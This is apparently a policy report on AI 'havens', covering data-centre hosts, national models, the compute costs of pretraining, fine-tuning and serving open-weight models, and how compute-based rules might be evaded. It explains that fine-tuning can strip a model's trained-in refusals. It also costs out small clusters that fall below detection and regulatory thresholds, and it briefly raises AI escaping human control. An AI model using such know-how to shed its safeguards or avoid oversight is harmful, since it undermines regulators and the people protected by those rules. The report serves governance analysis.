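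**Johor** is the Malaysian state next to Singapore. In April 2026 its largest site had slightly more computing power than OpenAI's Abilene campus, which had about 250,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) until it doubled in May. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI expects 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, or between 190,000 and 420,000 H100e for Johor.

The site's operator, DayOne, is a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Chinese data centre company GDS. Chinese companies, including ByteDance, reportedly rent much of the capacity in Johor. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in data centres across South-East Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that American rules kept out of China.

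This is the closest example so far of a working haven, though the licence rule of November 2026 closed most of the route. The Chinese companies were avoiding American export controls, not safety rules, and the US government could end the arrangement because it controlled the chips.

**Batam**, an Indonesian island a short ferry ride from Singapore, has a site with enough computing power for almost three training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Oracle owns the chips and, as an American company, is subject to American courts.

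**Sines**, on the Portuguese coast, hosts a site that the British company Nscale owns and the American company Microsoft uses. If the projection for 2027 is right, the site will grow almost fifteenfold in eighteen months. As an EU member, Portugal applies the AI Act, so the site's attractions are power and land rather than looser rules.

**Saudi Arabia** has large plans but little confirmed computing power. Epoch AI's table lists no Saudi site, though it focuses on the United States and may miss large sites in other countries. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in May 2025. That November, Humain received permission to buy up to 35,000 GB300s on the same terms as G42, and xAI agreed to use a planned 500 MW data centre in the kingdom. As in the Emirates, the government is paying for a site that needs American chips and is counting on an American developer to use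 them.

### What models have these states trained?

Hosting brings a country rent and investment, but not the weights of the models trained there or the knowledge of how to train them. Malaysia can tax and inspect the site in Johor, but if the site's customers left, Malaysia would have no frontier model or research team. In addition to hosting, the Emirates, Switzerland and France have developed their own models.

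Their training compute can be estimated from published figures. In an ordinary model that uses all its parameters (its weights) for every token, training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. Falcon 180B, an Emirati model, has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so it took

6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

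| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute compared with a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | UAE | September 2023 | 4 × 10²⁴ | About a fifth of GPT-4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | July 2024 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Over half of Llama 3.1 405B |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | September 2025 | 6 × 10²⁴ | About 1/80 of Grok 4 |
| K2-V2 | UAE | December 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | About 1/100 of Grok 4 |

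The figures for Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4 are outside estimates, because their developers have not published what they used.

**The Emirates.** The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The model scored about 70% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That matched GPT-3.5, from 2022, and put Falcon roughly a year behind the leading models. GPT-4 had scored 86% six months before Falcon's release.

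Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, more cheaply by post-training an open-weight model from Alibaba, even though the Emirates had promised to cut AI ties with China. The university then trained K2-V2 from scratch. In the university's own tests, K2-V2 beat an Alibaba model of similar size released fifteen months earlier.

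**Switzerland.** Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the language model Apertus on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer. It performed roughly like Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024, so it was about a year behind good open-weight models and further behind the best closed ones. Its developers followed stricter rules than many companies do, leaving out websites that had opted out of AI training and designing the model to meet Swiss law and the EU's AI Act.

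Mistral, a private French company, has come closest to the frontier. Mistral Large 2 scored 84% on MMLU, just below GPT-4's score from sixteen months earlier. The company trained its successor, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, these chips would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the number in a training run that a 40 MW site could host.

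Observers disagree about how good this record is. Abecassis and colleagues describe Mistral's performance as below but comparable to that of frontier models. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, says Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere have come nowhere near parity. MMLU scores can't settle the disagreement, because many models now do well on that old exam and differ much more on long or difficult tasks.

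The gap in compute is clearer. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the largest known training run grew about 25 times, while the publicly backed models in the table stayed at 4–6 × 10²⁴ operations. Money alone doesn't explain the gap in Abu Dhabi, because renting enough chips for 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $105–210 million, a tiny part of what its funds hold. The city's institutions may have lacked the staff and experiments to use a larger run well, or may have seen no reason to pay for one when they could buy access to better models.

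### Could mid-sized states build a frontier model together?

Abecassis and colleagues argue in their memo that mid-sized states could succeed together where each would fail alone. Members could split the cost of training a model, since it stays the same however many people later use the model. Each would pay for its own inference, which costs more as its number of users grows. They would run a few joint research centres and share the resulting models, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as partial precedents.

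The memo rejects three cheaper options: relying on closed models, because a foreign government or company can withdraw access; relying on open-weight models, because governments may stop their release as they become more dangerous; and setting up separate national companies, because each would pay for the same research and infrastructure.

The memo's plan for computing power relies on public supercomputers, such as Germany's Jupiter with 24,000 chips, and on five planned EU "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each. In November 2026 the President of the European Commission said the plan was for seven gigafactories at about €30 billion. At the earlier price of $45 billion per gigawatt, that budget would buy around 0.8 GW, less than half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The members could train large models with that capacity, but could not match a leading developer's experiments.

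The memo projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations suggests a project could get near the frontier with much cheaper runs. The rest of the programme would cost far more than one run. The memo acknowledges that members would probably need to invest significantly more to keep up.

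In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht doubts that most national data centre plans serve a clear purpose. He sets out four possible aims: running AI for a few sensitive uses, running all of the country's AI, training specialised models, and training frontier models. Each needs different chips, buildings and security. He found that most mid-sized states planned for the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100 chips without choosing an aim, which left them in a "no man's land" with too little computing power to compete and no plan for using it.

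Part of that argument has since weakened. Leicht warned that renting out small amounts of computing power was a poor business, but rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. The equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips is also enough for three simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. He is still right that a state with that many chips would not have a large market share or a frontier developer.

In June 2026, after the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models, Leicht worked out in *The Moonshot* what a serious joint project would need. He imagines a core of the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join later. His budget for four years comes to about $500 billion:

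| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to keep political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Temporary computing power | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

Leicht says he is no expert on chips and claims only that his figures are the right order of magnitude. His largest cost item is plausible. He expects the chips to need 5–6 GW, which would cost $225–270 billion at $45 billion per gigawatt, and he adds a premium for inexperience. The chips would equal about 7.5 million H100s, more than the five best-resourced developers had combined at the end of 2025. But they would draw only about half the power that OpenAI expects to use in 2027, well before the four-year project would end.

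The staff budget covers about seven founders, 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, and 3,000 technical employees. Most would have to come from the leading developers, because the project would need the unwritten knowledge they have. Leicht thinks the project might release a frontier model within two years if everything went well, but he doesn't expect governments to try.

The two sides disagree most about whether partial success would be worth having. Abecassis and colleagues think a project that missed the frontier would still leave its members with researchers, data and useful infrastructure. Leicht answers that importing American models is cheaper as long as they remain available, and that a second-rate model won't protect anyone if they don't. But a country seeking sovereignty may still want its own model for military or confidential work that doesn't need the best system,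 as he partly concedes. Whether a model matches the best is also the wrong test for a haven from stricter rules, because a model six months behind the frontier may still be able to do what those rules were meant to prevent.

Both plans also depend on American chips. The memo, which aims to reduce members' reliance on foreign-owned computing power, acknowledges this in a note. Leicht expects the US government to interfere once the project looks likely to succeed. He proposes a "coercion shield" in which, if the US government blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold ASML's lithography machines and other supplies that American chip companies need. He calls this a highly risky bet, and it would use up much of the members' bargaining power.

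Paraguay or Iceland couldn't make that threat. A coalition with ASML on its territory could, but it would include EU members that already have strict AI laws, and many governments would have to agree on looser ones. The states best able to resist American pressure are therefore unlikely to form a haven together.

### How much freedom does a host have?

A host that depends on foreign chips, tenants and military protection may have little freedom to set its own rules, since it could lose any of them. The Emirates depends on the United States for all three. It gave up Chinese partnerships to get chips, and if OpenAI stays away, it can't offer the campus to any developer it likes. Its air defences include American Patriot and THAAD missile systems, and American troops are stationed near the site.

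But the published terms restrict who may use the chips and where they may go. They don't specify what safety rules the Emirates must impose on the models that customers train. A developer that wanted to avoid European law could still rent chips in Abu Dhabi from an approved cloud company, if the US government didn't object. An American developer would gain much less, because it would still have to obey American orders there. The Emirates is therefore free to be permissive about work that the United States tolerates, but has little room to defy American rules.

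Hosts can also gain leverage over their tenants. Brookings warns that moving large data centres is slow and expensive, so a host could put pressure on the United States in a diplomatic dispute. Leicht imagines a more extreme case in which a host seizes its imported chips and changes sides during a conflict between the United States and China. The host would lose its supply of new chips, but in a short crisis 2 million H100e might matter more than future deliveries.

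So far the Emirates has used its money and diplomatic ties to obtain more chips, and there is little sign that it has bargained for looser AI rules. Some of G42's own computing is in the United States, where Epoch AI lists it as a user of a data centre at Lake Mariner, New York. The Emirates would have more bargaining power in 2028 if its sites reached the projected 2 million H100e and American developers relied on them.

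## Which kinds of AI work could a permissive state host?

A permissive state could specialise in the AI work that other states restrict, rather than host a whole developer as Abu Dhabi hopes to. Some of that work needs few chips. Pretraining a frontier model takes tens of thousands, but a company can fine-tune a downloaded model on a few hundred and run a copy on eight.

### Pretraining

Pretraining can happen far from users because no user is waiting for a response, so a site in northern Norway would work as well as one on the outskirts of a big city. The developer sends the training data to the site, the chips process it for months, and the finished weights fit on a few hard drives.

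The 10²⁶ training run calculated earlier needs at least 29,000 H100s for 100 days and a core team of perhaps 150 to 300 people, most of whom can work from another country. A developer might do such a run abroad to avoid copyright limits on training data, reporting requirements for large runs, or a future cap on training.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. As Kaplan describes it, each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The proposal is voluntary, but if governments made it binding, a haven could offer to host training runs that broke the limits.

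### A strong model that anyone can download

A haven can also skip pretraining by building on a model with open weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and put its weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). No open-weight model had come so close to the top before, though open-weight models still trail by several months in some areas, such as cyber capabilities.

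Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3, released in July, with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNews reported in *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) that K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte download. That takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page for Dell customers lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips that can run K3. The server has eight chips and draws about 15 kW, as much as 15 American homes.

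Export controls do little here, since even the repealed American control on model weights applied only to closed models.

Xu (许, 2026) explains in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* that the download leaves out the training data, the models that scored K3's work and parts of the training software. Moonshot had created 51 million "sandboxes", isolated temporary computers in which K3 could install software, edit files and run tests. A haven that wanted to build K3's successor would have to recreate much of this.

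### How much compute does fine-tuning take?

K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token. The earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token counts only these active parameters, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), so K3 needs

6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ ≈ 6.3 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) notes in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* that Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens or chips it used to pretrain Kimi K3. Suppose it used 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as leading models used in 2024, and a company then fine-tunes K3 on one billion tokens of text such as medical records and textbooks.

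| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (assumed) | 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning | 1 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁰ |

Fine-tuning takes one 30,000th of the compute that pretraining does. If the guess about pretraining compute is wrong by a factor of two, pretraining still takes at least 15,000 times as much. With chips running at 20% of peak speed, fine-tuning needs about 900 H100-hours, which cost less than $3,000 to rent.

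Memory is a bigger constraint than speed. Tencent Technology estimates that K3's weights take up 5.56 TB in the 16-bit format common in training, and that training needs tens of terabytes in total because the system must also store corrections and intermediate results. If the total is 40 TB, the company needs 500 H100s just to hold it, although that many would finish the calculations in about two hours. Methods that adjust only a small set of added weights need fewer H100s.

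Five hundred H100s draw about 0.6 MW, which almost any state could supply, and a few engineers could run the job. The cluster would also fall below the threshold of about 760 H100s at which the American rule of November 2026 starts to restrict Chinese customers.

Some companies fine-tune on a larger scale. Heim and Koessler (2024) reported in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. At 1%, the same 500 chips would need about three weeks.

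### Why a developer's safeguards may not last

A company might fine-tune a model abroad because the law at home forbids weakening the model's safeguards or training on private data. Some safeguards, such as request filters and staff who close suspicious accounts, are outside the model and stay with the developer when someone downloads it.

Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Further training changes the weights and can undo the refusals. This can even happen by accident, when a company trains a model for an ordinary purpose and does nothing to preserve the refusals.

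Moonshot instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of its model by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for K3. Missing knowledge is probably harder to restore than a refusal is to remove, because someone has to supply it. But most of the ability survived the cuts, probably because it comes from general programming skill. Moonshot can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

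### Large-scale post-training

Post-training can turn a good open-weight model into a much stronger one. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The model's score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3, above Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and close to GPT-5.4 at 63.9.

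This took far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total, according to *Model Drop* (2026). Cursor did not confirm that it had used Kimi until users found references to it in Composer 2, so other governments might not know which model a haven's developer had started from.

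Reinforcement learning also needs more chips than pretraining to do the same number of operations in the same time. Running at 35% of peak speed, about 6,300 H100s could complete 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining in 100 days. At 10%, which is within Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning, the same number of operations would require 22,000 H100s, which would draw about 28 MW. The developer would also need ordinary processors to run the sandboxes. Each of Cursor's clusters for this purpose can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual computers.

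The work doesn't have to be near users, or even all in one place. Cursor used GPUs in three regions, and the copies of the model that attempted the tasks ran in both the United States and Europe. After each training step, Cursor sent those copies only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes at a time. A developer could therefore do part of this work in a haven, perhaps to avoid required safety tests or limits on training models in dangerous skills.

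### Running a model for users

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. Suppose each customer has K3 process 50,000 tokens a day, which is plausible for people who use it for programming. At 10% of peak speed, one eight-chip server could serve about 16,000 customers. Serving a hundred million would take about 120,000 H100s and 155 MW before cooling.

Moonshot ran short of chips after launching K3 and had to stop taking new subscribers for a time, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A small state could therefore run a powerful model for a government, a company or a criminal group much more easily than for the world's consumers.

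Distance matters more for this work than for training, but it usually doesn't matter much. A signal takes about 75 milliseconds to travel 15,000 km of cable, so a server on another continent might add 0.15 seconds to each exchange. That delay would be noticeable in a spoken conversation, where people often reply within 0.2 seconds, but not in a written answer that takes ten seconds. Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro that is two to three times faster, for twice the price. Doubling the speed would save five seconds on that written answer, more than thirty times as much as moving the server close to the user.

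AI agents that work for hours are even less sensitive to distance. If an agent sent 500 requests to a computer on another continent, the delays would total 75 seconds. The operator can avoid most of this delay by putting the computer next to the model.

Legal rules are often a better reason to run a model near its users. European law restricts sending personal data abroad, and governments often want their confidential data to stay in the country. A haven would find it hard to win customers who handle such data. It would appeal more to operators who wanted to avoid content rules, customer identity checks or record-keeping duties.

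### The activities compared

The staff figures in this table are rough estimates, and the power figures leave out cooling.

| Activity | Chips and power | Technical staff | Time | Benefit of being near users | Rules a developer might escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with 10²⁶ operations | 29,000–78,000 H100s; 37–100 MW | 150–300 | 100 days | None | Copyright, reporting duties, caps on training |
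| Large-scale post-training of K3 | 22,000 H100s; 28 MW | Dozens to 150 | 100 days | None | Safety tests, limits on dangerous skills |
| Fine-tuning K3 | 500 H100s; 0.6 MW | A handful | Hours to weeks | None | Bans on weakening safeguards, privacy law |
| Running one copy of K3 | 8 B300s; 15 kW | One or two | Can start within days | Small | Identity checks, record-keeping |
| Running K3 for 100 million people | 120,000 H100s; 155 MW | Hundreds | Continuous | Some, mainly for speech | Content rules, privacy law |

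Norway or Paraguay could power any one of these, and few states are too small to host the fine-tuning job or a single copy.

### Do rules based on training compute still work?

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has to assess and reduce the risks. Heim and Koessler defended such thresholds in 2024 as a first filter, since regulators can measure compute before a model exists and it gives a rough idea of what the model will be able to do. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning added little to the total and many companies might fine-tune the same model.

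Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that this approach would fail if developers made most of their progress after pretraining, because more companies could then reach the frontier and regulators could no longer find them by looking for the largest runs. He relied partly on reports that gains from pretraining were stalling. That has not happened. Kaplan's charts show pretraining loss falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the argument also holds if both stages keep improving, and post-training has grown much as he expected.

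Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that the training that taught OpenAI's o1 to reason used less than 10% of the compute needed to pretrain its base model. Compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months at the time, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year.

Whether Composer 2.5 exceeds the EU threshold depends on which training is counted. If Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5 on 30 trillion tokens, the base model took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Adding Cursor's own training brings the total to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the threshold. This total assumes that Cursor's 85% share refers to operations, not cost or chip time.

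The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 partly solve this problem because they count later training as well as pretraining. But California's threshold is 10²⁶, so Composer 2.5 would still fall below it. Light fine-tuning is less likely to be covered. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the example above used one 30,000th.

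Governments could lower their thresholds, but they would then have to oversee many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Limits on pretraining loss would not help with post-training because loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes.

Defenders of compute-based rules can reply that a developer still needs many chips to compete. Large-scale reinforcement learning takes thousands, and serving millions of customers takes more. Even Cursor, which did well with a downloaded base model, has gone back to pretraining. It announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute and the million H100e at Colossus 2. By the estimate above, that would take almost 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

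This is a good reason to watch a company's total computing power as well as the size of each training run. The cancelled American reporting rules also covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, but that threshold is about 100,000 H100s, so they would have missed all the smaller jobs in the table. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute between different kinds of work, which would show a shift towards post-training if the developer cooperated. None of these measures would reveal a group fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on 500 chips in a haven.

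### What control over markets can do

Other states can regulate what their citizens buy from a haven's developers, as the EU does with its AI Act. Under the Act's preamble, a developer that trained a model on European books in a permissive state would still need a policy for complying with EU copyright law before selling the model in Europe.

This matters most to companies that need a lot of revenue. A developer that spends billions of dollars a year on compute can't recover the money from customers in Iceland or Bhutan. It needs access to large, rich markets, whose governments can demand documents and test the model before they allow it in. Those governments would find it harder to check what happened during training, because their inspectors have no right to enter the host state.

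Italy's dispute with DeepSeek shows the strength and the limits of this approach. In January 2025 the Italian privacy regulator asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's model weights and run the models on their own computers.

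Licences also give the original developer some control. According to Xu, companies that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot once they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in twelve months. A cloud company in a haven could therefore need a Chinese company's permission to keep selling access to K3 above that threshold, unless the haven's courts refused to enforce the licence.

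Market rules do little about harm that doesn't depend on sales. A criminal group could use a fine-tuned model to attack hospitals in countries where it has no customers, and a government could use one for its own military. A developer could also lose control of a model it had never released. In such cases, the threatened states would have to rely on criminal investigations, sanctions or pressure on the host government, and they might not know which state was the host until after the damage was done.

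## How fast is the cost of reaching a given capability falling?

In late 2026, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs at least 29,000 H100s for 100 days. If training methods keep improving at the pace researchers estimate, a developer that knew the newest methods could train an equally capable model on about 800 H100s in late 2028. A state too small to host frontier training now could therefore reach today's frontier within a few years, though the leaders would have much stronger models by then.

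### Three kinds of falling cost

People who say AI is getting cheaper may mean that chips cost less, that training takes fewer calculations, or that finished models cost less to run.

**Cheaper chips.** Analysts measure this trend in operations per second per dollar or per watt. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI, finds that the price of using AI has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. If the comparison is between logarithmic rates, the only reading that fits the summary's other examples, compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. A haven gains from this only if it can import the new chips. Scarcity can also raise prices, as in early 2026, when rents per chip-hour rose by about 30%.

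**Better training methods** reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency and measure it by comparing the training compute of older and newer models that perform equally well. These methods include cleaner data, better model designs and better reinforcement learning. A developer can apply them to chips it already owns, and export controls on chips do not restrict their use.

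**Cheaper inference** means that a finished model costs less to use. Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

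The cost of reaching a given capability falls fastest when the capability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. The longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average fall at 47% a quarter since 2023.

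Other methods give very different results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices and found that they fell by about 10% a year for the same model, but roughly halved after adjusting for quality. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models write much more text. Both this and the 13-fold figure can be true because customers often choose a newer model over the cheapest one that would do.

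Inference prices are a poor guide to training costs because their 13-fold rate of decline partly reflects changes in profit margins and in the size of the models people use. Applying that rate to the 10²⁶ run would give an unreliable estimate that 170 chips could complete it after two years.

### Estimating the gain in algorithmic efficiency

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known recent estimate, which is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

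They first had to compare models released years apart, which is difficult because an old model scores close to zero on today's hard tests and a new one gets nearly everything right on the old tests. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

They then assumed that capability depends on compute and methods in a simple way:

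capability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they needed models of different sizes that shared the same methods and data. They had three such families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell each year by a factor of

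e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9.

The weak point is *k*, which rests on only twelve models. The LLaMA 2 family gives a fourfold yearly gain and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives a 20-fold one. Allowing for statistical error widens the range to between 1 (no gain) and 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they did not have enough data to test.

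A direct experiment gives a much lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with publicly known methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, they come to 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the frontier run, and the experiment left out post-training and anything companies had kept secret.

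### The frontier run in one and two years

Dividing 29,000 chips by six gives about 4,800 after one year, and dividing by six again gives about 800 after two. The other estimates give very different results:

| Yearly gain | Basis | H100s after one year | H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Small runs with public methods | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 times | LLaMA 2 family | 7,300 | 1,800 |
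| 6 times | Average of three families | 4,800 | 800 |
| 20 times | LLaMA 3.1 family | 1,500 | 70 |

At the sixfold rate, the run would soon fall below several limits that governments use or might use. After one year it would draw about 6 MW before cooling, which is below the 10 MW above which satellites can detect most data centres. After fifteen months it would take fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. After two years it would need only slightly more than 760 H100s, the number at which the American rule on Chinese customers begins to apply. Renting the chips would by then cost $3–6 million instead of $105–210 million.

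The most important assumption is that the follower learns the new methods as soon as the leaders do. A developer without Anthropic's mostly secret methods might need far more than 29,000 chips even today.

The Swiss model Apertus took about as much compute to train as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, released seventeen months earlier, and performed roughly as well as the Llama 3 models. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, Apertus should have needed less than a tenth as much. Its stricter rules on training data probably explain only part of the difference.

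The example also assumes that post-training becomes cheaper at the same rate as pretraining, and that the model fits on the smaller cluster. Just holding a model as large as Kimi K3 in memory during training takes about 500 H100s, so 70 chips would be enough only if the new methods also made the model much smaller.

### More followers and stronger leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. Through the *access effect*, more developers can afford to reach a given capability. Through the *performance effect*, every developer gets more from the compute it already has, so those with the most compute can reach new capabilities first.

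Figures from Ho and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how quickly a haven would fall behind the frontier and how soon it could match today's best model. On their scale, leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, of which better methods alone would account for 0.30. A haven that kept the same chips and learned every new method immediately would therefore fall behind by 0.25 points each year, or about five and a half months of frontier progress. Yet with only a tenth of the compute behind today's best model, it would match that model in about fifteen months, and with a hundredth, in two and a half years.

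The access effect matters more when a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself. Suppose a law forbids training models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If a haven had such a model, it would be just as dangerous even if American companies had better ones, unless those companies used theirs to build defences.

If the danger or the benefit comes from being ahead of others, the performance effect matters more. A company with a second-rate model will struggle to win customers, and an army gains less from an AI hacker if a stronger AI defends its rival's networks. In these cases a haven would need enough compute to keep up, which is much harder for a small state to get.

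Some dangers involve both effects. If AI could escape human control once it reached a certain capability, the leaders would probably reach that capability first. Strict domestic rules might delay them, but a haven could still reach it later with far fewer chips.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A haven doesn't have to wait for training to become cheaper if another developer publishes a model's weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used Artificial Analysis's index of general capability to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

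The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier models had similar lags at release, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so the gap shows no clear sign of closing permanently.

The lag is longer on some other tests:

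| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, September 2026 | About 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks models can complete, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Cyber capabilities, autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the figures for the Epoch index and task length, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the cyber figure. The comparison of public and private benchmarks comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which predates the newest models. Private benchmarks are probably a better guide to general ability, because developers can train their models to do well on public ones. All of these comparisons use released models, and the leading developers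 may have stronger unreleased ones.

The lag can also change suddenly. In April 2026, the US government's AI testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Three months later, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which came much closer to those systems. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes the model's success to good work on known methods, done with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI had.

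Even the longest of these lags is well under two years, and a haven can run a downloaded model on eight chips. Published weights therefore spread a given level of dangerous capability faster than cheaper training does. Cheaper training would matter much more if developers stopped publishing their best models or governments forbade them to.

### Has pretraining sped up?

The sixfold estimate uses data up to 2025, and progress may have sped up since. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen.

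Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability its models typically gave to the correct next piece of text rose by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

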